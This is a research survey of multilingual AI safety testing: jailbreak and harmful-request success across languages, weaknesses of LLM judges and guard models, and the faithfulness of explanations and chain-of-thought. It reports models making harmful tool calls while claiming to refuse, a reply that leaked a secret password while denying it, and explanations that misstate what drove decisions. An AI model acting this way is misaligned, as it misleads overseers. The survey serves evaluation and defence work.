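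When a different translator was used, the commercial models' increase stayed similar for Igbo, going from 34.2 to 29.7 points, but fell from 4.3 points to 1.0 for Hindi. Given this and the small rise that remained after removing copyright requests, the evidence of extra admission by commercial models is strong for Igbo but weak for Hindi.

The harm rates are less certain. Native speakers checked GPT-4o's scores in English, Chinese and Hindi, but not in Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole. Automated checks in those four languages gave conflicting results. When the researchers translated a sample of answers to Igbo requests into English, GPT-4o judged 57.1% of them harmful, compared with 46.6% in the original Igbo, which suggests that it misses some harm in Igbo. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, scoring the original answers, rated fewer of them harmful than GPT-4o did in all four languages.

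The response-language result is more robust. The commercial models' harm rate rose from 48.7% to 54.1% with GPT-5.5 as the judge, and from 50.3% to 56.3% when GPT-4o scored English translations of the answers. No human checked the sorting of answers into refusals, deflections and failures, so small differences between those categories deserve little weight. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a joint exercise in which people did check the labels, also found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English.

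The four commercial models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The medium-sized open models are more recent, and their admission rate rose by only 6.8 points in the lower-resource languages. OpenAI's o4-mini, which the researchers tested separately, admitted 1.7% of the English requests but a larger share in every other language, reaching 18.9% in Lao.

The study also has no condition in which the model answers without being able to fetch a page, so it can't show whether retrieval makes refusal in Swahili worse than it already is in an ordinary conversation.

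### Other tests with mixed languages

Agents often work with English tools and documents whatever the user's language. *MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman et al., 2025) tests this by translating users' tasks into 11 languages and leaving the tools and other materials in English. On a set of 400 security tests, attacks on an agent running GPT-5-mini succeeded 32.7% of the time in English and 47.3% on average in the other languages. Translating the input into English first lowered that average to 40.4%, about halfway back to the English rate. Letting the agent decide whether to translate lowered it only to 43.3%.

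It is unclear how much of this comes from a language mismatch. Hofman and colleagues write in one place that they preserved the attack prompts exactly, and in another that direct translations of English attacks were enough to cause unsafe behaviour. If the attacks stayed in English, the agent faced a non-English task and an English attack together. If they were translated, the test is closer to tests of ordinary requests in other languages. The study also has no version with tools and documents in the user's language.

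A tool call can do harm by itself, which fetching a page usually doesn't. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models workplace tools and clearly unethical requests, such as filtering out job applicants by gender. It translated the system prompt along with the request, so there was less language mismatch than in Nawal and colleagues' main experiments. When the system prompt told models to refuse unethical requests, 14 of the 30 took harmful actions more often in Hindi than in English, four did so less often, and 12 showed no difference. Llama-3.1-8B took harmful actions in 1.2% of English cases and 40.2% of Hindi ones. Models can therefore be less safe in another language even when their instructions are also in that language.

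Claude Haiku 4.5 made no calls that could change data in that test, although it fetched pages for 77% of the harmful Igbo requests in the other study. *Lumen-bench* has no lower-resource languages like Igbo. A model may also treat fetching a page as harmless but not changing a hiring filter. Admission rates for one kind of tool are therefore a poor guide to those for another.

Bonás and colleagues also found models that objected to a request while carrying it out. Among cases with a tool call that could change something, 8.6% combined a harmful call with a refusal or ethical objection. The share ranged from 3.2% in Spanish to 16.1% in Chinese. When the researchers replayed these calls in a simulated company, 69% changed its records or files. A judge that read only the model's text could mistake such a case for a refusal. The exact frequency is uncertain because, in a small Portuguese sample,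 a human reviewer confirmed only two-thirds of the cases that the study's judge had put in this category.

Languages can also differ within a single request. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) splits each harmful request into the requested output, such as a guide, and its harmful subject. The researchers translated one part into Spanish or Chinese and left the rest in English, using the same 190 requests each time. If only the presence of two languages affected refusal, translating either part would have the same effect.

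Gemini 2.5 Flash in Spanish and Chinese, and DeepSeek in Spanish, refused about 5 points less often when the harmful subject was in the other language. DeepSeek showed almost no difference in Chinese. None of these four results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Mistral Small 4 showed a larger difference in Spanish, 13.7 points, which remained significant after correction. GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97% of the requests in every arrangement.

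Poor comprehension doesn't seem to explain the pattern in Gemini. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the requests that Gemini could correctly restate, the differences were 4.6 points in Spanish and 6.0 in Chinese. But the harmful subject was usually longer than the other part of the request, averaging 14 characters against 6 in the Chinese versions. Translating it therefore put more foreign text into the request, so the experiment can't separate the effect of how much text was translated from that of which part was translated.

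## Whether judges, guard models and explanations hold up across languages

Many of the harm rates above rely on a language model as the judge, sometimes in languages where no native speaker checked its grades. Developers also use guard models, which are separate classifiers that screen requests and answers for harm, and they ask models to explain their own decisions. Guard models are usually language models too, and the explanations come from the model being checked, so all three may fail in the same languages as that model.

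### A judge and human graders in ten languages

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tested a judge together in their *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, whose results appeared in January 2026. The participants were safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Singapore's institute tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Swahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

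The full set had 699 prompts, though some languages received only part of it. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, which try to make a model ignore its instructions, and 148 concerned privacy. Intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime had 100 each. A third model judged every answer, and people fluent in the language then graded it.

An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm. When the judge and the person disagreed, the person's verdict counted, so the judge's errors do not affect the published rates. On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable (the exercise does not reveal which model is which). In every language, the rate was above 80% for Model A and 60% for Model B, and within about 10 to 15% of the English rate.

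Both models usually did slightly better in English, but not for every kind of harm. They handled jailbreaks worst, especially outside English. In Japan's own run, jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Privacy scores were lower in English than in other languages, about 8 points below the best language for Model A and 14 for Model B. French and English scores differed by only about one point overall because French answers were better on privacy and worse on jailbreaks.

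The judge disagreed with the human graders most often in Japanese (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In the other four languages, including Kiswahili, the rate was 5% or less. Resource level doesn't explain this order. Differences in the prompts may explain part of it, since jailbreaks caused the most disagreement outside English and the Cantonese test, for example, included no jailbreaks. The rates also seem to combine disagreements about harm with disagreements about refusal. In French, the judge and the graders agreed on acceptability 97% of the time, but disagreed about refusal in 8% of the cases where refusal was graded.

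Most often, they disagreed because a warning at the start of an answer led the judge to accept the harmful help that followed. In one French test, the model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It replied that it could not reveal the password but could confirm that it was not "Delta012". The judge ruled that the secret was safe, even though the reply contained the password.

Other errors depended more on the language. Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation, perhaps because a blunt refusal can seem impolite, and the judge missed refusals that did not come at the start of the answer. It also labelled a Kiswahili answer beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a non-refusal. Given stories about a man defending his town with illegal ammunition, it accepted the English one, whose hero was called Caleb, and rejected the Farsi one, whose hero had an Afghan name.

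The human grades also have flaws. Japan's team reports that graders could see the judge's verdict, which probably made them agree with it more often. Several languages had only one grader, and the four Korean reviewers often disagreed with each other. The Cantonese grader applied Canadian law, under which T. S. Eliot's poems are out of copyright, so a prompt about copying one was no longer a request for something illegal.

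### How a judge can hide or create a safety gap

Japan's team published enough detail to show how much harm the judge missed. The table covers 400 Japanese answers from each model, excluding jailbreaks.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Unacceptable according to the judge | 41 (10.3%) | 11 (2.8%) |
| Unacceptable answers the judge accepted | 40 of 81 (49%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |
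| Acceptable answers the judge rejected | 0 | 0 |

The judge agreed with the graders on whether an answer was acceptable for 90% of Model 1's answers and 95% of Model 2's, but it missed about half or more of the harmful ones. Overall agreement is a poor guide when most answers are harmless, because a judge that accepts everything would also agree with the graders most of the time.

The harm rate that a judge reports depends on the true rate h, the share of harmful answers it misses (m), and the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags (f):

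reported rate = h × (1 − m) + (1 − h) × f.

Suppose 10% of a model's English answers and 20% of its Japanese answers are harmful. The judge misses 10% of the harmful English answers and 49% of the harmful Japanese ones, and never flags a harmless answer. It reports harmful rates of 9.0% for English and 10.2% for Japanese, so a real gap of 10 points appears to be only 1.2 points.

The judge can also create a gap between languages where none exists. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful in both English and another language, and the judge misses 10% of the harmful answers in each. If it also wrongly flags 8% of harmless answers in the other language but none in English, the measured harm rate is 16.2% in the other language and 9.0% in English.

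If people have measured m and f, we can recover the true rate:

h = (reported rate − f) ÷ (1 − m − f).

For the second language, this gives (0.162 − 0.08) ÷ 0.82, or 10%. The correction needs separate error rates for each language and probably for each model, since the same judge missed 49% of one model's harmful Japanese answers and 63% of the other's. Small samples also make the correction imprecise, since with only 81 harmful answers, a measured miss rate of 49% could plausibly reflect a true rate from 38% to 60%.

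### When the judge has to read two languages

In the joint exercise, the judge often had to compare a prompt in one language with an answer in another. Japan's team found that 62% of outputs in one of its tests were in English. One model answered over 75% of Telugu prompts and half of Cantonese prompts in English. The exercise doesn't report the judge's errors separately for these cases, so it cannot show whether mixing languages made grading harder.

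One Telugu case suggests that the judge has weaknesses besides poor reading of the language. The prompt asked how to run a deepfake advertising campaign featuring a brand's spokesperson without permission. Both models refused in English. When given the prompt in Telugu, one of them wrote step-by-step instructions in English and ended with a short ethics section. The judge accepted the answer because it discussed ethics. The instructions were in English, so poor reading of Telugu can't fully explain the mistake.

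*The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites other work from 2026 in which LLM judges scored lower-resource languages more generously. In a safety test, this would hide harm. The study by Nawal and colleagues fits this pattern, since GPT-4o found more harm in Igbo answers after they were translated into English. But a second judge found less harm in the original answers than GPT-4o did, so the direction of the error is uncertain. A proper test would give the judge the same request and answer in every combination of languages, with human grades for each.

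### How a guard model reads a policy and a conversation

A guard model takes a policy and a conversation as input and checks whether the conversation breaks the policy. In Llama Guard, an early example from Meta, the policy is a list of risk categories. *PL-Guard* (2025), a Polish safety benchmark, describes a version with 14 categories and support for eight languages. This version can classify both the user's request and the model's answer.

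*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a guard model that covers 17 languages. The guard reports whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, which categories each one violates, and whether the model refused. Like Llama Guard, it uses categories fixed in training, whereas "dynamic" guards apply rules that the operator supplies with each conversation.

The operator's rules are often in English even when the conversation is not. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested this mismatch in ten African languages. It started from questions by 155 health workers, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries. One question was about a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from harm.

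For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules beginning with words such as "If", "Always" or "Never". A rule for the smoking question might forbid the assistant from suggesting that young smokers are safe. Two other models then wrote conversations of three to five turns, some following the rules and others breaking at least one. Google Translate produced the versions in African languages. When the policy is in English and the conversation is in Hausa, the guard has to detect when a Hausa sentence breaks an English rule.

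Abdullahi and colleagues compared eight guards and seven general-purpose models in three conditions. They scored each model by F1, which falls when a model misses violations or raises false alarms.

| Model | All English | English policy, African-language conversation | Both in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
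| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| Average of all 15 models | 83.5 | 66.7 | 61.7 |

Changing the conversation's language lowers the average by about 17 points. Translating the policy to match lowers it by another five points, and 11 of the 15 models do better with the English policy. This suggests that the mismatch between policy and conversation doesn't cause most of the first loss, since removing it should then have restored much of the average. Lu and colleagues likewise found an advantage for English instructions.

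Poor translation may explain part of the further fall. Before filtering, the Igbo policies averaged 43% on an automatic quality check, compared with 92% for the Igbo conversations. Abdullahi and colleagues then kept only pairs in which both parts scored above 70%, but the remaining policies may still be translated less well than the conversations. DynaGuard and two other models clearly improved when the policy was translated, so a guard's behaviour in one condition doesn't reliably predict its behaviour in another.

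Error rates also differ a lot between languages. With English policies, a subset of the models misclassified 19% of the Swahili conversations and 41% of the Ewe ones. The main type of error can change too. CultureGuard missed violations most often in English, where its F1 score was highest. Its lower scores in African languages must therefore come largely from false alarms, which would block harmless conversations.

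### Training guards for more languages

PolyGuard's training data contain 1.91 million pairs of requests and answers. About 1.47 million are machine translations of an English dataset, and the rest come from real conversations with chatbots. Kumar and colleagues labelled the English examples automatically and gave each translation the same label as its original.

This works only if translation preserves the harm. In a check of 50 examples per language, the majority-vote safety labels for the original and translated versions agreed closely (0.94, where 1 is perfect). Individual graders agreed much less, at 0.46. Translation therefore seems to add little error, but people disagree about what counts as harmful even in English.

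On the PolyGuard project's own test of 29,000 translated examples, PolyGuard scored an F1 of 87 for detecting harmful requests and 74 for harmful answers. Llama Guard 3 scored 68 and 66. The test comes from the same source as much of PolyGuard's training data, which favours PolyGuard.

It also had the highest average of the guards compared on outside tests, but its results varied widely. It scored 94 in English and 86 in the other languages on MultiJail, but 72 and 35 on XSafety. Every other detector also did worse outside English on XSafety, most by a large margin. These drops may come partly from XSafety's labels, which other guard models supplied.

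In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) tried to make a guard model work in 100 languages by training it on only 13. They translated a set of harmful requests into all 100 languages and used XLM-R, a multilingual text model, to turn each translation into a vector. They averaged the vectors for each language and grouped the languages into eight clusters by how close their averages were. They then chose one or two training languages from each cluster, assuming that what the guard learned in Hindi, for example, would carry over to languages that XLM-R represents similarly.

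The larger version of CREST has about 0.5 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Bansal and Mishra report that it beats other guards of its size and is competitive with guards at least five times larger. They tested it on 11 lower-resource languages that were not in the training set, including Hausa, Pashto and Sinhala.

The non-English versions of the six main benchmarks are machine translations, so those scores don't show how well CREST handles slang or the way speakers of those languages phrase a threat. Bansal and Mishra also tested CREST on existing multilingual test sets, which include naturally collected text, but they combined the languages in each set into one score, which could hide a weak result in any one of them. CREST returns only "safe" or "unsafe" and doesn't take an operator's policy as input. It therefore doesn't have to match a policy to a conversation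 in another language, but it also can't apply local rules.

### Telling a refusal from an unusable answer

*AfriGuard* tests guard models on requests written for particular African countries. Each scenario has both safe and unsafe requests, so a guard can't succeed just by flagging sensitive topics. In the ten African languages, nearly half of the guards had F1 scores of about 53 or lower at separating safe requests from unsafe ones. The best open general-purpose model, a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen adapted to African languages, scored 90.6.

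Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful requests, while most of the other guards tended to flag harmless ones. If an operator replaced a guard of the first kind with one of the second, the total number of errors might hardly change, but users would go from too little protection to unnecessary blocking.

A guard that reads only the request can't check whether the model's answer is a proper refusal. To evaluate answers, *AfriGuard* uses GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge to score safety and language quality separately. Some other candidate judges blocked unsafe material or declined to grade it, which is another way automated oversight can fail. The table gives scores out of 100 for three models' answers to safe and unsafe requests.

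| Model | Safety: African languages | Safety: English | Language quality: African languages | Language quality: English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

Llama's answers in African languages were mostly unusable. The project calls many such cases "incidental non-assistance", meaning the model gives no harmful help only because its answer is incomplete, garbled or off-topic. A judge that checks only for harmful help would count these answers as safe, as with the small models' failed answers in the study by Nawal and colleagues. Similarly, many Telugu answers in the joint exercise were acceptable only because they were unrelated to the question.

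The project also trained a small classifier to recognise refusals. It scored over 90 F1 in both English and the African languages, while an existing multilingual detector scored below 70. The training refusals all came from one model, Grok 3, which was told to refuse clearly and give reasons. Real refusals are more varied, so the classifier may do less well on indirect ones like those the joint exercise found in Farsi.

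### English explanations for decisions in other languages

An English-speaking supervisor may rely on a system's English explanations to oversee how it handles requests in Hindi. *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a customer writes in Hindi that a payment has left their account but has not arrived. The model summarizes this in English only as a failed transaction, so a support worker reading the summary would not know that the money was missing.

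Banerjee and colleagues tested whether the language of an explanation matters by giving Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B inputs in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. The models had to choose a label, copy the words in the input that supported it, and write a short explanation. The explanation was in the input's language in one condition and in English in the other. The supporting words always stayed in the input's language, so the researchers could test them the same way in both conditions.

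They used two measures of faithfulness, here meaning whether the cited words really influenced the decision:

- Comprehensiveness is the share of cases in which the label changes when the cited words are hidden. A high value means the model needed them.
- Sufficiency is the share of cases in which the label stays the same when everything except the cited words is hidden.

In one example, the input said in Hindi that it was raining, so a woman took an umbrella and left the house. The model had to decide whether this supported the statement that she used an umbrella because of the rain. When it explained its decision in Hindi, it cited both the rain and the umbrella, and hiding those words changed the decision. When it explained in English, it cited only the rain. That explanation sounded reasonable, but hiding the cited words did not change the decision, so the decision did not depend on them.

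The three tasks of this kind were judging whether one statement follows from another, checking a claim against a text, and recognising hate speech. The table averages the results over the four languages. In each cell, the first figure is for explanations in the input's language and the second is for explanations in English.

| Task and model | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, Qwen | 61.1% → 46.8% | 31.8% → 41.2% |
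| Inference, Llama | 63.5% → 56.0% | 29.4% → 36.3% |
| Fact checking, Qwen | 62.5% → 25.3% | 31.1% → 53.4% |
| Fact checking, Llama | 32.2% → 22.1% | 57.6% → 65.1% |
| Hate speech, Qwen | 66.0% → 55.8% | 28.1% → 36.0% |
| Hate speech, Llama | 82.7% → 76.2% | 15.7% → 20.7% |

Comprehensiveness fell in all 24 combinations of task, language and model, and the fall was statistically significant in 19. The largest fall, from 57.9% to 10.1%, was for Qwen on fact-checking in Hindi. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every combination, so the models didn't understand the inputs any worse.

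English explanations could still look better to a reader. In 12 of 16 combinations for the inference and fact-checking tasks, the cited words matched those marked by human annotators more closely when the explanation was in English. For hate speech, this was true of only half the combinations. In one Chinese example, the model left the slur out of its cited evidence when it explained in English, although the slur had been decisive in the Chinese version.

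Banerjee and colleagues treat the rise in sufficiency as further evidence that English explanations are tidy summaries rather than records of how the model decided. But sufficiency and comprehensiveness add up to about 90% in almost every case in the table, so they may be measuring much the same thing. If asking for English made the label less sensitive to missing words in general, comprehensiveness would fall and sufficiency would rise even if the model cited the same words. Hiding random words of the same length would show how much of the change comes from this lower sensitivity.

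### Whether models depend on their written reasoning

A model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, which is called chain-of-thought. This text helps an overseer only if the answer depends on it. Researchers test this by changing the reasoning and checking whether the model becomes less confident in its original answer. If the probability was z with the original reasoning and z′ with the altered version, the size of the effect is

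drop = log z − log z′.

If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the natural log probability drops by 1.10, which suggests that the answer depended heavily on the reasoning. If the probability falls only to 0.85, the log probability drops by 0.06, and the model could probably have produced the answer without the reasoning.

Resck and colleagues applied this test to four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using the same 1,347 exam questions in eight languages. Half of the subjects, such as medicine and world religions, mainly require knowledge, while the rest, mathematics and logic, require working out the answer. They altered the models' reasoning in four ways and measured how the drop changed with each tenfold increase in the amount of text available in a language. A negative figure means models depend more on their reasoning in lower-resource languages.

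| Change to the reasoning | Knowledge questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the first third | −0.08 | 0.24 |
| Replace every character with a dot | −0.15 | 0.08 |
| Replace one word with its opposite | −0.16 | 0.01 |
| Rewrite the first three quarters | −0.22 | −0.03 |

On knowledge questions, the effect was significant for every change except the first. Replacing one word affected 4% of the answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. When it affected an answer, the effect was about as large in both languages. Resck and colleagues suggest that models can often recall an answer in English and ignore a mistake in the reasoning, while in Yoruba they more often have to follow the reasoning they have written. On mathematics and logic, models need the reasoning in every language, which would explain why the pattern doesn't appear on those tasks.

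The result is less certain for the lowest-resource languages. The models produced usable reasoning and an answer for 97% of the English questions but only 35% of the Yoruba ones, and those 35% may not be typical. In some languages, the model that altered the reasoning also changed more than the one word it was supposed to. Adjusting for how much it changed the text reduced the effect on knowledge questions from −0.16 to −0.08, but the effect remained significant.

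This finding need not contradict that of Banerjee and colleagues, even though one study reports more faithfulness outside English and the other reports less. Resck and colleagues compared languages with each other, whereas Banerjee and colleagues kept the input's language the same and switched only the explanation to English. The reasoning that Resck and colleagues studied came before the answer and could influence it, while Banerjee and colleagues had the model choose its label first and then justify it.

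Where the studies overlap, their results agree. When Banerjee and colleagues kept the input and explanation in the same language, comprehensiveness was higher than in the all-English condition in 18 of 24 combinations. The evidence a model states can therefore be more closely tied to its decision in Hindi than in English, and that tie can weaken when the model has to explain a Hindi decision in English. Neither study tested a model that reasons in English about a question in Yoruba before answering it.

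Resck and colleagues conclude that monitoring a model's reasoning may be most informative in lower-resource languages. That is true only if the overseer can read the reasoning well enough to notice problems, and automated judges may be less reliable in those languages. Even when reasoning drives an answer, it can leave out other influences. In another study that Resck and colleagues cite, models almost never mentioned misleading hints that researchers had planted in the questions, whatever the language.

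## Testing and running systems that mix languages

An assistant that handles seven languages has 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 possible combinations of query, context and response language. Few teams can test them all, and the usual shortcut leaves out some of the most common combinations.

### Which combinations to test

The shortcut starts with everything in English and changes one role at a time, which takes 1 + 3 × 6 = 19 combinations. It shows which role causes a problem for English speakers, but it never tests two non-English roles together, so it omits (de, en, de), the Helene question, which is probably the most common mismatch in practice. It also omits (de, de, de), so testers can't distinguish the effect of a mismatch from the model's weakness in German.

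Adding up the separate effects doesn't fill these gaps. In Zhan and colleagues' data, subtracting the loss for each role from the same-language score predicts a joint success of 0.577 when all three languages differ, but the measured score was 0.705.

For a system that answers in the language of the question, a different set of 19 is more useful. For each non-English language L, it contains:

| Combination | Situation |
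|---|---|
| (en, L, en) | An English speaker relies on documents in L |
| (L, en, L) | A speaker of L relies on English documents |
| (L, L, L) | Everything is in L |

With (en, en, en) as the shared baseline, the total is again 1 + 3 × 6 = 19. These are the combinations in the formula for the average effect of mismatch, so they separate that effect from the difficulty of each language. Amiraz and colleagues used this design for Arabic and English, and it is reasonable to infer that it also works for seven languages. The design still leaves out requests where only the response language differs, such as an English speaker asking for a Chinese summary of an English email. Fully crossing English with each of the other six languages adds those cases and takes 1 + 6 × 7 = 43 combinations. This still leaves out pairs of non-English languages, such as a Hindi question about a Chinese document.

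Logs of real requests can narrow the choice further. If 60% of a German company's requests are (de, en, de), 25% are (de, de, de) and 10% are (en, de, en), three combinations cover 95% of its traffic. Nobody seems to have tested whether choosing combinations this way catches more faults, but it at least focuses testing on the combinations people use most.

Traffic is a poor guide to which languages need safety tests, however. As Nawal and colleagues point out, anyone with a translation tool can exploit a language in which a model's safeguards are weak. A company with no Igbo-speaking customers still needs to know how its assistant responds to a harmful request in Igbo.

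### How many cases to test

Nawal and colleagues found that harm rose from about 50% to 57% when commercial models had to answer in the page's language. Suppose a team wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. If it uses different requests in the two conditions, the number it needs in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

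= 7.84 × (0.2500 + 0.2451) ÷ 0.0049 ≈ 790.

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two harm rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk, and 0.84 to the 80% chance.

Using the same requests in both conditions takes far fewer. What matters then is c, the share of requests whose verdict changes in either direction:

n = 7.84 × [c − (p₂ − p₁)²] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

In the experiment by Nawal and colleagues, 263 of 1,448 pairs changed, so c was about 0.18. That gives 7.84 × (0.18 − 0.0049) ÷ 0.0049, or about 280 pairs, so the team needs 560 answers instead of 1,580. Pairing helps because some requests are harmful in almost any language and others in almost none, and these differences cancel when each request is compared with itself. If the two verdicts on a request were unrelated, c would be 0.50 and the formula would give 790 again.

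The formulas are standard, but the value of c comes from one experiment, so a team would have to estimate its own in a pilot. The figure of 280 also assumes independent pairs. If each request supplies five pairs, for example from five models, and their results have a correlation of 0.2, the sample has to be 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as large, or about 500 pairs.

Zhan and colleagues allow for this by resampling their 90 underlying items instead of the 2,430 outputs per model. The gap of 0.113 between the best and worst response languages then has a 95% interval of 0.083 to 0.156.

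When 18 combinations are each compared with a baseline at the 5% level, about one would look significant by chance even if language had no effect. The simplest correction, dividing the 5% by 18, raises the number of pairs required from 280 to about 525.

Models also change their verdicts after trivial changes to the input, such as different spacing. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested 19 guards, which decide whether an AI agent may take its next step, by translating only the user's request. As a placebo, it changed only the spacing of the English request. TS-Guard changed 9.3% of its verdicts when the request was in Turkish and 4.5% when only the spacing differed, so about half of the apparent language effect was noise. With gpt-oss-120b, the placebo changed 12.7% of verdicts.

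A few requests can also strongly affect the results in their data. The 1,220 agent steps came from only 58 user requests. Translating one of these, a question about hotels in Paris, into Turkish raised the share of its steps that TS-Guard blocked from 12% to 92%. Long requests with several numbered tasks were especially prone to such jumps, so Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest translating long requests and including a lower-resource language as a low-effort first check.

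### What to record

A log entry needs the language of each role, including the system prompt, and the passages the model received. If the system translated a passage, the log should keep both versions. Separate scores then show where an answer went wrong. Four possible results for the Helene question illustrate this:

| Result | Both articles found | Supported by the passages | In German |
|---|---|---|---|
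| More than $11 million, in German | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More than $11 million, in English | Yes | Yes | No |
| $751 million, in German | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The articles give no figure for ALDI", in German | No | Yes | Yes |

Each failure needs a different fix. The English answer calls for better control of the response language, the $751 million answer calls for a check that the context supports it, and the answer with no figure for ALDI calls for a better search.

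For harmful requests, the log should record whether the model called a tool, whether the answer was harmful and, if not, whether the model refused or merely failed. Nawal and colleagues recommend scoring tool admission and harm separately, since either can rise without the other. Researchers have tested most of these scores individually, but the benefit of keeping all of them in one running system is an inference. The harm and support scores also need checking against a sample of human grades in each language, because a judge's error rate in English is a poor predictor of its error rate in Japanese.

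### What government testers recommend

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science drew recommendations from its joint exercise in ten languages. They are advice and not legal requirements:

- Adapt test prompts to the language and culture instead of translating them literally.
- Try several judge models, wordings and prompt languages, and flag borderline cases for a person.
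- Add labels for invented, off-topic, meaningless and mixed-language answers.
- Use a varied group of human graders, with cross-checks and blind grading.
- Run each test more than once.

The Network also suggests that developers train and test with material originally written in the languages of the countries where they deploy a model, especially the languages it officially supports. The official list can leave out languages that people use with the model. One of the two models in the exercise officially listed only English, although it could answer in other languages.

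These recommendations respond to problems the testers encountered, but the exercise wasn't designed to measure how much each one would help. For Cantonese, a native speaker had to edit the machine translations heavily because they kept switching to Mandarin. The results come from a single run per language, apart from consistency checks in a few languages.

Adapting prompts to local settings also makes paired comparisons between languages less reliable. If a tester replaces an American institution with a Kenyan one in the Swahili prompt, a difference in harm between the English and Swahili responses may come from the new content rather than the language. A sensible compromise is to use close translations to compare languages and locally written prompts to estimate how safe a model is for its actual users. The Network warns that full equivalence is hard to achieve even when testers rewrite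 every prompt from scratch.

### Translating documents before the model answers

If models handle mixed languages poorly, an operator can translate the retrieved passages into one language. Ranaldi, Haddow and Birch (2025) tested a method called CrossRAG in *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Task*. It searches Wikipedia in many languages, keeps the five best passages and translates them into English with Google Translate. The model then answers in the language of the question.

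The table shows how many points CrossRAG gained over giving the model the same passages untranslated. In each cell, the first figure is the gain in accuracy (whether the output contains the reference answer), and the second is the gain in the share of the reference answer's three-character sequences that appear in the output.

| Model | MKQA | MLQA | XOR-TyDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8 / 2.3 | 1.3 / 2.7 | 5.5 / 2.6 |
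| Command-R | 2.2 / 2.3 | 2.8 / 2.7 | 1.6 / 2.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.0 / 3.9 | 3.2 / 3.5 | 1.6 / 1.6 |

The accuracy gains are approximate because some of the paper's averages don't fit its breakdown by language. On MKQA, for example, the paper reports that Command-R gained 2.2 points overall, but 2.7 in higher-resource languages and 5.2 in lower-resource ones. The overall gain must fall between those last two figures. A modest benefit is still credible for these models, all from 2024, because each improved on every dataset by both measures.

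CrossRAG increases the language mismatch between question and documents, since a Korean question that might have had Korean passages now has only English ones. Accuracy still rises, perhaps because the models process English better or because they do worse when the passages are in several languages. Searching all languages without translating anything gained 5.4 to 7.1 points over searching only the user's language, which was more than translation added.

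One question, in Korean, was who made the song "Barbie Girl". The search returned three Korean passages about other Barbie productions and two English ones about the song. Given the untranslated passages, Llama-3-8B credited Mozart and some contemporary pop producers. When everything was translated into English, it correctly named the group Aqua. GPT-4o answered correctly without translation, so stronger models may need it less.

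Translating only the question takes less work, and Park and colleagues attribute much of its success to evidence being concentrated in English. But in Ranaldi and colleagues' tests, searching English Wikipedia with a translated question scored 5 to 17 points below CrossRAG. The translation can also be wrong. When a Spanish user asked who wrote variations on "Campanita del lugar", the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", Google Translate rendered the title as "Tinkerbell of the Place", and the search returned articles about Peter Pan instead of Mozart.

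### What translation costs

Errors in translated documents measurably lower accuracy. When Ranaldi and colleagues replaced Google Translate with GPT-4o, CrossRAG's accuracy rose by another 1.3 to 3.5 points. After they trained Llama-3-8B on 18,000 translation examples, it did about as well with untranslated passages as the original model did with GPT-4o's translations, so an operator who can train a model may not need to translate documents.

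Moon, Kim and Verma (2025), in *Quality-Aware Translation Tagging in Multilingual RAG system*, tested a variant with a weaker translator, smaller models and passages translated into the language of the question. Results for Korean and Finnish ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 2.5. Chinese gained 2.3 to 6.5 points even though only 5% of the Chinese passages needed translating, compared with 23% of the Korean ones on the same dataset, so something besides translation may have contributed.

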